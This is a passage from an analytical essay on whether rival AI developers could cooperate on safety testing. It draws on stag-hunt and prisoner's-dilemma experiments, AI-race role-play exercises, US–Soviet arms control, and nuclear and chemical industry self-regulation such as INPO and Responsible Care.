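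The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such promises are sometimes worthless. In the earlier stag hunt between two companies, a company that intends to skip its tests gets 3 if its rival tests and 2 if its rival doesn't, so it has a reason to promise that it will test. Cooper's players had no such reason to lie, because the safe option paid the same whatever the other player did. In 2000, Gary Charness tested a game in which players did have that reason, and found that messages still helped considerably when players sent them before choosing. They helped less when players chose first and sent the message afterwards, perhaps because recipients then suspected that the sender was just trying to influence them.

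In 2002, John Duffy and Nick Feltovich compared the effects of messages and of seeing a partner's previous move. Messages increased cooperation more in the stag hunt, while seeing the previous move increased it more in the prisoner's dilemma. Public pledges by AI executives may therefore be valuable if their companies face a stag hunt and mostly lack confidence in each other. If companies gain more by exploiting a rival than by cooperating with it, they need records of what the rival has done.

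### Groups made in the laboratory

Talk and repetition change what players expect. Chen and Li (2009), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, tested whether a common identity changes what they want. They sorted people into groups, many of them by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Participants then played a series of games in which they divided money with members of their own group and the other group. When the partner was from their own group, they showed 47 per cent more charity, meaning concern for a partner who had less than they did, and 93 per cent less envy of a partner who had more. They were also more likely to choose the option with the largest combined payoff, and Chen and Li calculated that matching people within groups raised expected earnings.

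Chen and Li estimated these effects largely from players who already knew their partner's move, so the results are good evidence about preferences. When players were ahead, they gave the partner's payoff a weight of about 0.32 if the partner was from the other group and 0.47 if from their own group, with the rest on their own payoff. When they were behind, the weights were about −0.11 and −0.01.

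These weights are large enough to turn the earlier prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but only between members of the same group. With a partner from the other group, exploitation is worth about 3.4 and mutual cooperation 3, so defecting is still better. With a partner from the same group, exploitation is worth only about 2.6, so cooperating is better if the partner cooperates too. A common identity of this strength would therefore make cooperation possible in a single round, but the trust threshold is about 74 per cent, so each side would still need to be fairly confident in the other.

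Other experiments suggest that group identity is less powerful. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2007), in *Individual Behavior and Group Membership*, found that sorting people into groups did not affect their behaviour in strategic games unless a player's group watched, its members shared in the payoff, or both. Of these conditions, only having the group watch does not change the payoffs. Players became more aggressive when their own group was watching and tended to become less aggressive in front of the other group. An executive who negotiates a testing agreement in front of her own staff and investors may likewise drive a harder bargain than she would in private.

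The effect of group identity can also depend on players' beliefs about each other. Guala, Mittone and Ploner (2013), in *Group membership, team preferences, and expectations*, varied what players knew about each other's groups in a prisoner's dilemma with more than two possible moves. Group identity raised cooperation consistently only when both players knew they belonged to the same group and each knew that the other knew. If identity only made people care more about fellow members, knowing the partner's group should have been enough. One of the study's three methods for creating groups produced no sense of identity.

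Group identity can change people's choices while payoffs stay fixed, but its effect depends on what makes the group salient and what members expect of one another. Chen and Li's evidence for changed preferences comes mostly from decisions about how to divide money after the other player has moved. Two developers deciding whether to open their models face more uncertainty, as Guala and colleagues' players did.

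Experimenters use artificial groups because they can assign people to them at random. Goette, Huffman and Meier point out that random assignment isolates the effect of membership itself, whereas people in existing groups may have joined because they were already alike. When they compared artificial groups with groups whose members had spent time together, members of the second kind favoured each other more strongly and enforced norms differently. Joint testing teams would more closely resemble the groups with real social ties, so Chen and Li's figures could understate the effect of years of working together.

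People who cooperate well within their group don't necessarily cooperate more with outsiders. In field experiments in Israel, members of kibbutzim, which are communities built on sharing, cooperated more with other kibbutz members than with city residents. With city residents, they cooperated no more than city residents did. Chen and Li's participants were 13 per cent less likely to punish a member of their own group for bad behaviour. In a repeated game, this leniency could prevent needless retaliation, but it could also let a partner get away with skipping tests.

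### Experiments and games about AI races

Few experimenters have put people in the position of an AI company. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. This is surprising given the payoffs. If a player had to choose at the start between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe, Safe would be the better choice at the lower risk only if she thought her opponent at least 68 per cent likely to play Safe. At the higher risk, 3 per cent would be enough.

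The researchers later added a treatment with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, in which 64 per cent of choices were Unsafe. People may therefore notice the difference between low and high risk but ignore differences among high risks. However, this group took part later and included many more South Africans, so the difference in Unsafe choices may not be due to risk alone. At such a low risk, two players who always chose Unsafe would also earn slightly more than two who always chose Safe, so it is hard to call their choice a failure of cooperation.

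The finding that players copied each other is more relevant to beliefs. In the main analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the last round. Allowing each pair its own baseline level of risk-taking reduced the figure to about 1.3, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The tendency to take risks when behind was similarly fragile. Players may copy an Unsafe move because they expect more of them, want to retaliate, or hate to lose, and the experiment wasn't designed to tell these motives apart. Participants' attitudes to risk in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices.

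Role-play exercises are more realistic than laboratory experiments but less controlled. In Intelligence Rising, four teams typically play governments, such as those of China and the United States, and companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a game usually takes four to five hours, and its creators learn more from games played in person than from the online version. Facilitators who looked back on 43 games reported that teams often reached international agreements and then struggled to keep them, and that races destabilised the simulated world.

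Those observations resemble the difference between starting and sustaining cooperation, but they are weak evidence about its causes. The designers want the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risks as well as explore possible futures, and players may respond to that purpose. Nobody randomly assigned teams to trust or distrust their rivals. The premise can also determine the outcome. In one session of a different exercise, AI Futures, the scenario made the American government cautious and competent, and the players agreed on a pause that kept humans in control. In another session, the scenario made the Chinese government the cautious and competent one, and the AIs won.

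Exercises are more useful for finding practical obstacles. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report that in a simulated crisis, governments depended on the information the developer chose to give them, and international negotiations moved too slowly to help. The researchers suggest using public funding and procurement, which are outside incentives, as leverage to obtain more information.

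### From students to companies

The small sums in most experiments are an obvious weakness, but possibly not the most serious one. *Friend or Foe?* (List, 2006) studied an American television show whose contestants played something close to a prisoner's dilemma for between $200 and more than $22,000. Stakes on the British show *Golden Balls* averaged over $20,000. About half the contestants on each show cooperated, so large prizes don't eliminate cooperation. However, the contestants were on television, and those who expected their partners to defect would get nothing whatever they did. In a true prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a defector would have left them worse off than defecting.

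Unlike all these players, companies make decisions in groups. A 2003 review of experiments by Tim Wildschut and colleagues found that groups behaved more competitively than individuals playing the same games. Members of a group can encourage one another to act selfishly and call it loyalty. Cooperation rates among individual students may therefore overstate how much company boards would cooperate, though boards also have lawyers, written policies and more time to consider the consequences.

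Findings about which way a factor moves cooperation, and why, should carry over best to AI developers. If strangers fail to cooperate when their trust threshold is high, companies with the same payoffs have the same problem, and their managers are unlikely to be less worried about being exploited. The percentages carry over poorly because no one knows what weight a developer gives to a rival's profits, and a label that doubles cooperation among undergraduates might have no effect on a company that has already spent months estimating its payoffs.

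Laboratory groups last for an hour or two. Constructivists expect interests to change over years, so a null result after one session is weak evidence against their view. Students in an experiment also have to play the game they are given, while a developer that dislikes the payoffs can change the game by lobbying for a new law, buying its rival or hiring away the rival's testers.

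## Superpower arms control as a historical test

Unlike groups in a laboratory, the United States and the Soviet Union had decades in which their interests could change. They competed for power worldwide and shared a danger that neither could remove alone. Nye (2011), in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, describes them as playing a positive-sum game of avoiding nuclear war and a zero-sum game of political competition at the same time. AI developers are in a similar position if a serious accident would hurt them all while the market rewards whoever is ahead.

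### Five areas of nuclear learning

In his 1987 article, Nye examined five areas of the nuclear relationship and found that the degree of learning varied among them. The table applies his definitions of simple and complex learning to what happened in each area.

| Area | What changed | Kind of learning that fits best | Cooperation that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive power | Leaders stopped expecting to win an all-out nuclear war | Partly complex | An unwritten rule against fighting each other directly |
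| Control problems | Both sides saw that accidents and slow messages could start a war | Simple | A hotline (1963) and agreements on accidents (1971) and incidents at sea (1972) |
| Proliferation | Both sides put stopping the spread of the bomb above helping some allies | Partly complex | The Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) |
| Arms-race stability | Both sides accepted limits on missile defences and launchers | Disputed | The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the first limits on offensive missiles (1972) |
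| Force structure | Each side copied or countered the other's weapons | Mostly simple | Little until the late 1980s |

Soviet leaders took years to absorb what the hydrogen bomb meant. In 1954 the premier, Georgy Malenkov, said that a new world war would mean the end of civilisation, and his colleagues made him back down. Two years later Khrushchev declared that war was no longer inevitable. The armed forces were still arguing in 1965. Nye records that a Soviet general called it a dangerous illusion that thermonuclear war could serve political ends, and a lieutenant colonel replied that ruling out victory led to "moral disarmament". Nye also cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis's suggestion that American restraint may have owed more to officials' moral scruples and concern for public relations than to fear of escalation. If Gaddis is right, learning about the bomb's power explains only part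 of that restraint.

Control problems are the clearest case of simple learning. During the Cuban missile crisis, official messages took hours to get through, and eight months later the two governments agreed to a direct teletype link. Neither had to think better of the other to want faster messages. American officials also spoke publicly about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authority, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, which would make Americans safer too. An AI developer has the same reason to share its method for keeping AI agents inside a test environment with a rival, as long as the method doesn't also improve the rival's product.

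In 1957 the Soviet Union promised to help China build a nuclear bomb. It withdrew the offer in 1959, and China tested its own bomb in 1964. By 1968 Moscow and Washington were sponsoring a treaty to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. Their priorities had changed, which suggests complex learning. But the treaty also preserved their lead over almost everyone else, so unchanged self-interest would explain it nearly as well.

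The two sides cooperated least on the weapons themselves. In March 1970 a Senate panel urged a halt to tests of missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The United States deployed such missiles that year, and the Soviet Union followed within about five years. One side sometimes learned by copying the other. According to a Pentagon official whom Nye interviewed, the US Air Force accepted that missiles on trains might be safe enough in garrisons after it saw the Soviet Union base its SS-24 missiles that way. Such copying can reduce the danger of war without any agreement, because a state whose missiles can survive an attack has less reason to fire first.

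New technology also undid earlier lessons. In his later article, Nye recalls that strategists had concluded by 1946 that a larger arsenal would not guarantee an advantage, and that a force able to retaliate was enough. Hydrogen bombs then became small enough to fit on missiles that could arrive in under an hour. The superpowers feared that small arsenals would not survive, so they built enormous numbers of additional weapons. If AI developers agree on a set of safety tests, new models may make those tests obsolete much sooner.

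### How the case against missile defence reached Moscow

The ABM Treaty is the best-known example of rivals apparently adopting the same idea. In a 1992 article, the political scientist Emanuel Adler attributed the treaty to an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and want governments to act on them. American strategists and scientists, many of them at the RAND Corporation, Harvard and MIT, had concluded that defending cities against missiles could make war more likely. If one side builds defences, the other may fear that its enemy plans to strike first and shoot down the few missiles left to retaliate. The side that feels threatened then builds more missiles, and neither side is safer.

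Adler traces how this idea spread. Several of the people who developed it in the late 1950s joined or advised the Kennedy administration, which gave it political backing. American scientists also explained it to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences and at smaller meetings organised by the Harvard chemist Paul Doty. Soviet scientists could then make the case to their own officials. The treaty later turned the idea into rules that each government expected the other to follow.

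The United States took years to persuade the Soviet Union to limit missile defences. In January 1964 William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, suggested over lunch to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, that both countries give up large missile defences, according to Dobrynin's memoirs, quoted in Nazarkin's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021). The Soviet Union had already begun to build one around Moscow. At a summit in June 1967, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why such defences were destabilising. Kosygin was bemused, according to the National Security Archive (2021). He thought it moral to defend one's people and immoral to threaten another's. Yet in May 1972 his government signed a treaty that allowed each side only two sites with 100 interceptors each.

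Later events give Adler some support. When President Reagan announced a new missile defence programme in 1983, Soviet leaders accused him of trying to deny them the ability to retaliate, an argument close to the one that had puzzled Kosygin. But they had reason to use that argument against an American programme whether or not they believed it.

### Cost, parity and politics at home

Soviet leaders may have signed because circumstances had changed, without anyone having persuaded them. Foster told Dobrynin that a major defence system would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. The thesis *Russia, the Soviet Union and Arms Control 1899–1987* concludes that the need to move resources into the civilian economy was Moscow's most persistent reason for negotiating seriously. It also finds that the Soviet Union signed agreements only once it had reached military parity, and that while behind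 it would negotiate and keep building. The timing fits, since the Soviet Union had far fewer intercontinental missiles than the United States in the early 1960s and slightly more by about 1970.

Domestic politics limited what the United States could have built anyway. In 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping the American missile defence system. The army completed only one site, in North Dakota, and closed it within months. The treaty therefore prohibited much that Congress was unlikely to fund, so it may have been a fairly shallow agreement for the Americans, in the sense used by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom.

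Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once, because people disagree about what arms control is for. The ABM Treaty, for example, attracted supporters who variously wanted disarmament, stability or an American advantage. A testing agreement between AI developers could similarly win over engineers who fear accidents, lawyers who fear lawsuits and executives who expect their own model to do well.

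Between 1967 and 1972, Soviet scientists heard more of the American case, the Soviet Union caught up in missiles, and the United States approved a missile defence system of its own. Any of these could have changed Soviet policy, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right. Kosygin rejected the American argument when McNamara made it to him in person, so persuasion probably wasn't enough without the other two changes.

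A better test of the idea's influence is how a government acted once it thought missile defences might work. The United States had developed the case against them, but it pursued new ones from 1983 and left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build a limited system against states such as North Korea. It had evidently not accepted the idea deeply enough to keep to it once the expected benefits changed.

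A shared term can hide conflicting goals. Cameron (2025) argues in *Negotiating Primacy* that, in the talks that led to the START I treaty of 1991, each superpower used "strategic stability" to justify its own goals. This disputes the long-held scholarly view that both sides accepted strategic stability, the aim of reducing each side's incentive to strike first, as the basis of their cooperation. In Cameron's account, the treaty reflected the American version of the term because the United States prevailed, and it laid the groundwork for an era of American military primacy. AI developers could likewise agree on the word "safety" while the strongest of them decides which tests count.

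### Why détente decayed

Détente, the relaxation of tension in the 1970s, weakened within a few years of the 1972 agreements. Both sides kept seeking influence in the Third World, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The following month, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, a treaty limiting offensive weapons.

American support had been weakening before the invasion. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the ABM Treaty, became one of Carter's fiercest critics. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, attributes his campaign partly to spite and partly to a conviction that the Soviet Union was growing stronger and taking more risks. Carter's team expected SALT II to help win votes in Congress for modernising American weapons, while Nitze feared that the treaty would make it impossible to reduce the most dangerous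 Soviet systems. Both sides wanted a secure American deterrent but disagreed about how the treaty would affect it.

Some of the alarm was mistaken. In 1979 Henry Kissinger predicted that American nuclear weakness would increase Soviet risk-taking exponentially, but Nye judges that the opposite happened. False estimates of Soviet intentions could therefore weaken détente as much as accurate ones.

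### Gorbachev's learning and Soviet decline

Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, went much further than the leaders of the 1970s. He stopped nuclear tests for about eighteen months while the United States continued its own. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 troops without demanding an equal cut in return. When a state is willing to make concessions that the other side doesn't match, that is one sign that its interests or identity have changed.

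Stein (1994), in *Political learning by doing*, attributes the change to Gorbachev's learning. He came to office with few fixed views on security, listened to experts, and was highly motivated to learn because he wanted domestic reform. He tried policies, saw some of them fail, and gradually came to understand the Soviet security problem differently. Part of his new thinking was that the Soviet Union could not make itself secure by making others insecure. This shift comes close to the change of identity that Wendt describes.

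Other scholars give more weight to economic decline. In the winter of 2000–01, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued that slowing growth, a huge military burden and isolation from the world economy left Soviet leaders with few alternatives to retreat. They pointed out that many conservatives and officers who did not share Gorbachev's ideals also accepted the need to cut back. If they are right, unilateral troop cuts are weaker evidence of new interests, because a government short of money gains from them whatever its rival does.

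Stein had already argued that changes in relative power don't determine policy. In 1983 the CIA expected political and economic factors to do little to restrain the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. Yuri Andropov, who led the country from 1982 to 1984, inherited much the same economy as Gorbachev later did, but he walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles after NATO began to deploy its own. Andropov ruled for only fifteen months, was ill for much of that time and faced a shorter period of stagnation, so the comparison isn't decisive. Still, it suggests that decline made a change of course attractive without determining which course a leader would choose.

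The two explanations also overlap. Stein says that Gorbachev was motivated to learn because he wanted domestic reform, and he wanted reform largely because the economy was failing. Some of her evidence comes from a 1993 interview with him, when he had reason to present his record as a process of discovery. His speeches don't show which explanation is right either. They sounded orthodox until March 1985 and reformist afterwards, but Stein points out that a Soviet politician could not have spoken freely before becoming leader.

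### What lasted

If cooperation lasts only when interests change, the cooperation Gorbachev achieved should have outlasted that of détente. In some respects it did. CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, argues in *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* that the goodwill after the Cold War survived even the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. It allowed the two governments to quickly negotiate another treaty in 2002, limiting each to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads. A similar setback in the 1970s might well have stopped negotiations.

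The two treaties, however, lasted about equally long. The ABM Treaty, a product of détente, was in force for almost thirty years, from 1972 to 2002, and the INF Treaty for thirty-one, from 1988 to 2019. The ABM Treaty survived the invasion of Afghanistan, Reagan's missile defence programme and a Soviet radar that Moscow later admitted was a violation. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty partly because of North Korea and Iran, and from the INF Treaty partly because of China, all of which were outside the treaties. It also accused Russia of cheating on the INF Treaty.

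The friendlier relationship between Moscow and Washington did not last. According to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*, the end of automatic hostility between them seemed to promise a far more cooperative world. But by 2023 Russia had suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Gorbachev and his advisers had long since left power, and Stein cites Nye's observation that shifts in political power determine whose learning matters. Russia may have cooperated in the 1990s largely because it was weak, in which case its interests had changed less than they seemed to.

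The record suggests that rivals with unchanged interests can keep a specific agreement for decades, but that a change in what leaders want allows them to make concessions they would otherwise have refused. The contrast therefore doesn't support the stronger claim that cooperation lasts only when interests change.

### A test designed to isolate socialisation

In the superpower cases, ideas and incentives changed together, but Johnston looked for cases in which they diverged. In *Social States* (2008), he studied China's conduct in international security bodies between 1980 and 2000, focusing on decisions that could limit China's power and for which others offered few material rewards or threats. If China cooperated anyway, socialisation became a more plausible explanation. Alongside persuasion and social influence, he added mimicking, in which newcomers copy a group's habits because they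 don't yet know how to behave in it.

One of Johnston's cases is the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which China signed in 1996. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so the ban threatened to preserve an American lead in weapons data. A government focused on relative gains should have stayed out. Johnston concluded that social influence was a major reason China signed, because Chinese officials didn't want China to look responsible for wrecking a popular treaty.

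For persuasion, he looked at the ASEAN Regional Forum, an informal body where Asian and Pacific governments discuss security. Chinese diplomats were suspicious of it at first. By the late 1990s, some who worked on it were arguing, both in public and inside their own government, that states could make one another more secure through dialogue.

This design is stronger than a comparison of détente with Gorbachev, but it doesn't rule out incentives as an explanation. China finished a series of tests less than two months before it signed the ban, so it had less to lose by signing, and it has still not ratified the treaty. The diplomats who came to value the forum also had careers that depended on it. And persuading a few foreign ministry officials is not the same as persuading the armed forces. To study AI developers in a similar way, researchers would look for safety commitments that put a company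 at a disadvantage when no law, customer or investor required them, and then find out which of its staff had argued for them.

### Proving that learning caused a policy

To show that learning explains a policy, a historian must show that experience changed someone's beliefs or goals and that this change altered what the government did. Levy identifies problems with both steps. Measuring how a leader's thinking is organised is difficult and time-consuming, and leaders often cite the lessons of history to justify what they already wanted to do. Even when someone does learn, the lesson may not spread to others. One study that Levy cites attributes the US government's failure to learn from the Bay of Pigs invasion partly to the personal risk to subordinates of telling the truth.

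Simple learning also explains little in its most rational form. If a leader updates probabilities exactly as the evidence warrants, the evidence explains the new policy and the leader's thinking is not a separate cause. Levy compares this to adjustment to a changed environment. By this reasoning, a developer that accepts shared testing after an accident may have learned, but any competent company would have made the same choice. Learning explains more when two leaders draw different conclusions from the same events, as Andropov and Gorbachev may have done.

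Policies can also change without anyone changing their mind. Levy mentions a model in which individual learning is not central to how foreign policy evolves. For example, advocates of a failed policy may lose influence while people who always opposed it gain power. Gorbachev replaced many senior officials, so some of what looks like Soviet learning was turnover. A developer's new safety policy might likewise come from a new head of safety who already held those views at a previous employer.

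In 2012 Jeffrey Knopf showed that scholars also mean different things by nuclear learning. Some mean that a government has grasped basic facts about the weapons, while others mean that it has drawn the right conclusions from those facts. They also disagree about whether an organisation can learn or only the individuals in it. The journal's *Editor's Note* (2012) summarises his conclusion that the best concept depends on the purpose of the analysis. Knopf thought it especially important, for reducing the risk of war, to ask whether rivals had learned the same thing. If one AI developer learns the value of restraint while its competitor learns the value of speed, the first may only become easier to exploit.

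### How far a few cases can go

A single case can refute a universal claim, so the ABM Treaty counts against the view that rivals must change their interests before they can cooperate for long. The exception would be if both governments had already changed their interests by 1972, but there is little evidence of that. If Stein is right about Gorbachev, his case also counts against the view that leaders only ever adjust their means.

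These cases can't show how often either route works. The same leaders and crises affected all five of Nye's areas, so they are not independent tests. The rivalry also ended without nuclear war, and historians can't know how much of that outcome was luck. The superpowers' record contains almost nothing about fines, lawsuits or licences.

The ABM Treaty is the best evidence that rivals can cooperate without changing their interests, but compliance with it was unusually easy to monitor. Missile defences needed large radars that took years to build and that satellites could photograph, and the treaty prohibited each side from interfering with the other's satellites. Much of shared safety testing is far harder to check.

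## Safety self-regulation in the nuclear and chemical industries

American companies that run nuclear reactors and chemical plants answer to a government, unlike the superpowers, which no government could punish for breaking a promise. In the 1980s, the firms in each industry also promised one another to meet higher safety standards than the law required. Each industry's programme followed a disaster that had damaged the whole industry's reputation, but only the nuclear programme had strong penalties.

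### Inspection by other utilities

In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission told the industry to police its own standards alongside stricter federal regulation, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO's chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) says that every company licensed to build or operate a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it continuously. *NRC's Relationship With INPO*, a 1991 report by Congress's audit office (GAO), describes INPO's criteria as broader and stricter than the federal minimum.

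The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods in 2011, while considering them as a model for oil companies. A team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. The team analysed the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write and review its report. It also watched operating crews handle simulated emergencies.

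INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president met the 26 utilities' chief executives in a private room and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5, which no site had received since the late 1980s, meant a shutdown. At the dinner that followed, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1, which made up about 40 per cent of the total. It shared useful lessons with the whole industry without naming the plants they came from. INPO argues that staff speak frankly to inspectors only if they trust that outsiders won't use what they say.

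One other company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sees the ratings. It is a mutual insurer that covers damage to the utilities' own plants, and it charges less for highly rated sites. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none had ever tried. The oil spill commission expected the insurer's board to quickly discuss ending such a utility's cover.

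The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can go further than the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and close a plant. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began to report serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but was not satisfied with the company's response. Its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When Philadelphia Electric proposed a restart plan, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Criticism from other utilities had much more influence once the plant couldn't reopen without the regulator's consent.

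### Shared fate and a new profession

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to explain how the nuclear industry changed after Three Mile Island. Officials told Rees that each utility had previously behaved like an "island unto itself". The utilities learned from the accident that one badly run plant could turn the public and the government against all the others. This corrected a belief without changing their interest in staying in business, since they now saw that their survival depended on plants they didn't own.

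Rees also credits what he calls industrial morality, a shared idea of how a responsible nuclear professional behaves. INPO set out what each plant role required of its holder, which fits Wendt's account of roles and interests. Inspectors on loan from utilities could take these standards back to their own plants. INPO expected utilities to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

It is hard to distinguish this change of identity from fear of the regulator in the interviews, because a manager moved by either would talk about professionalism. Rees gave the regulator some of the credit, and called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" in a 1997 article.

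Federal law also makes the utilities financially dependent on one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, an operator's own insurance pays the first $500 million of public claims after an accident. If claims exceed that, the owners of all 95 participating reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible surcharge of 5 per cent. A company with ten reactors could owe more than $1.5 billion for an accident at another company's plant. This gives it a reason to want that plant to be safe, even if it doesn't care about the other company.

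The utilities also had less to lose by cooperating than most competitors would. When they founded INPO, most sold electricity at regulated prices in exclusive territories, so a utility that helped another run a better plant didn't lose customers to it. Some now compete, and INPO reports that they still share safety information but keep power-market data to themselves. This suggests that such cooperation can continue after competition begins, although by then the utilities had cooperated for years, and the insurer and regulator were still in place.

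American reactors have become much more reliable since 1979, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. It is uncertain how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also strengthened its oversight after the accident, and utilities have a financial incentive to run reliably. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites an INPO executive as saying that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. INPO and the NRC still failed to catch serious corrosion in the reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio early enough. The NRC then changed its inspections to detect a weak safety culture sooner. The Union of Concerned Scientists has faulted both organizations for lenient inspections and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

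### Promises without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989 as a condition of membership. Like the utilities, the companies had learned that an accident at one firm could damage the reputation of all of them. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990.

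Responsible Care's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could comply with this code by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the form. The trade association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It relied on helping companies that fell behind and embarrassing their executives in front of other executives.

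King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least. For each line of business and year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

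Companies were more likely to be members if they were larger, better known, or polluted more than others in the same line of business. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but after 1990 non-members began improving faster while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have improved non-members more than members, by drawing public attention to them.

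They also explain why a heavily polluting company might want to join. Membership made companies look alike to outsiders who couldn't measure their conduct, and after an accident a member could claim to have followed accepted practice. The programme gave companies that changed very little some protection from critics and lawsuits.

### Why it matters who joins

These figures are hard to interpret because companies could choose whether to join. Suppose that membership has no effect, and that the companies most eager to join are those whose processes are hardest to clean up. If their plants cut pollution by 2 per cent a year and other companies' plants cut it by 5 per cent, anyone who simply compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the programme slowed its members' progress. If the most eager companies were instead those already planning large cuts, the same comparison would make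 the programme look effective, even though its members would have made those cuts anyway.

King and Lenox therefore also compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between companies. The slower improvement among members was then no longer statistically significant. But this method can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox concluded that the programme probably hadn't sped up improvement, and were more cautious about saying that the programme had slowed it.

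Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed the problem with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but shouldn't directly affect pollution at the plant under study. In their example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make joining more attractive to Dow. All of Dow's plants would then become members, including one in Louisiana that faced no such pressure. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants outside the programme gives a fairer estimate of the effect of membership. The method fails if Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and then uses it in Louisiana.

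Their data covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 per cent compared with statistically equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of average progress. The exact figure is uncertain, but neither this study nor an earlier draft found that membership reduced pollution on average. The draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a somewhat smaller sample and mostly found no difference, though some of its estimates showed increases of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution per employee.

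Accidents seem to be an exception. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used similar methods on 2,963 plants and found that membership made accidents less likely. The contrast with pollution makes sense if companies respond to losses they bear themselves. An explosion can destroy a company's own equipment and kill its own workers, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours.

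### What outside certification added

The programme's managers accepted part of the criticism. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), they said they had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member had to get third-party certification.

Two studies tested the effect of that requirement by comparing members with non-members between 1996 and 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities.

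These results don't rule out a small improvement from certification. If the original programme had already reduced accidents, certification may also have had less room to reduce them further. Still, the results give reason to doubt that audits can repair a weak agreement. An auditor can confirm that a company has a proper management system even when the plant pollutes as much as before.

### Testing three explanations

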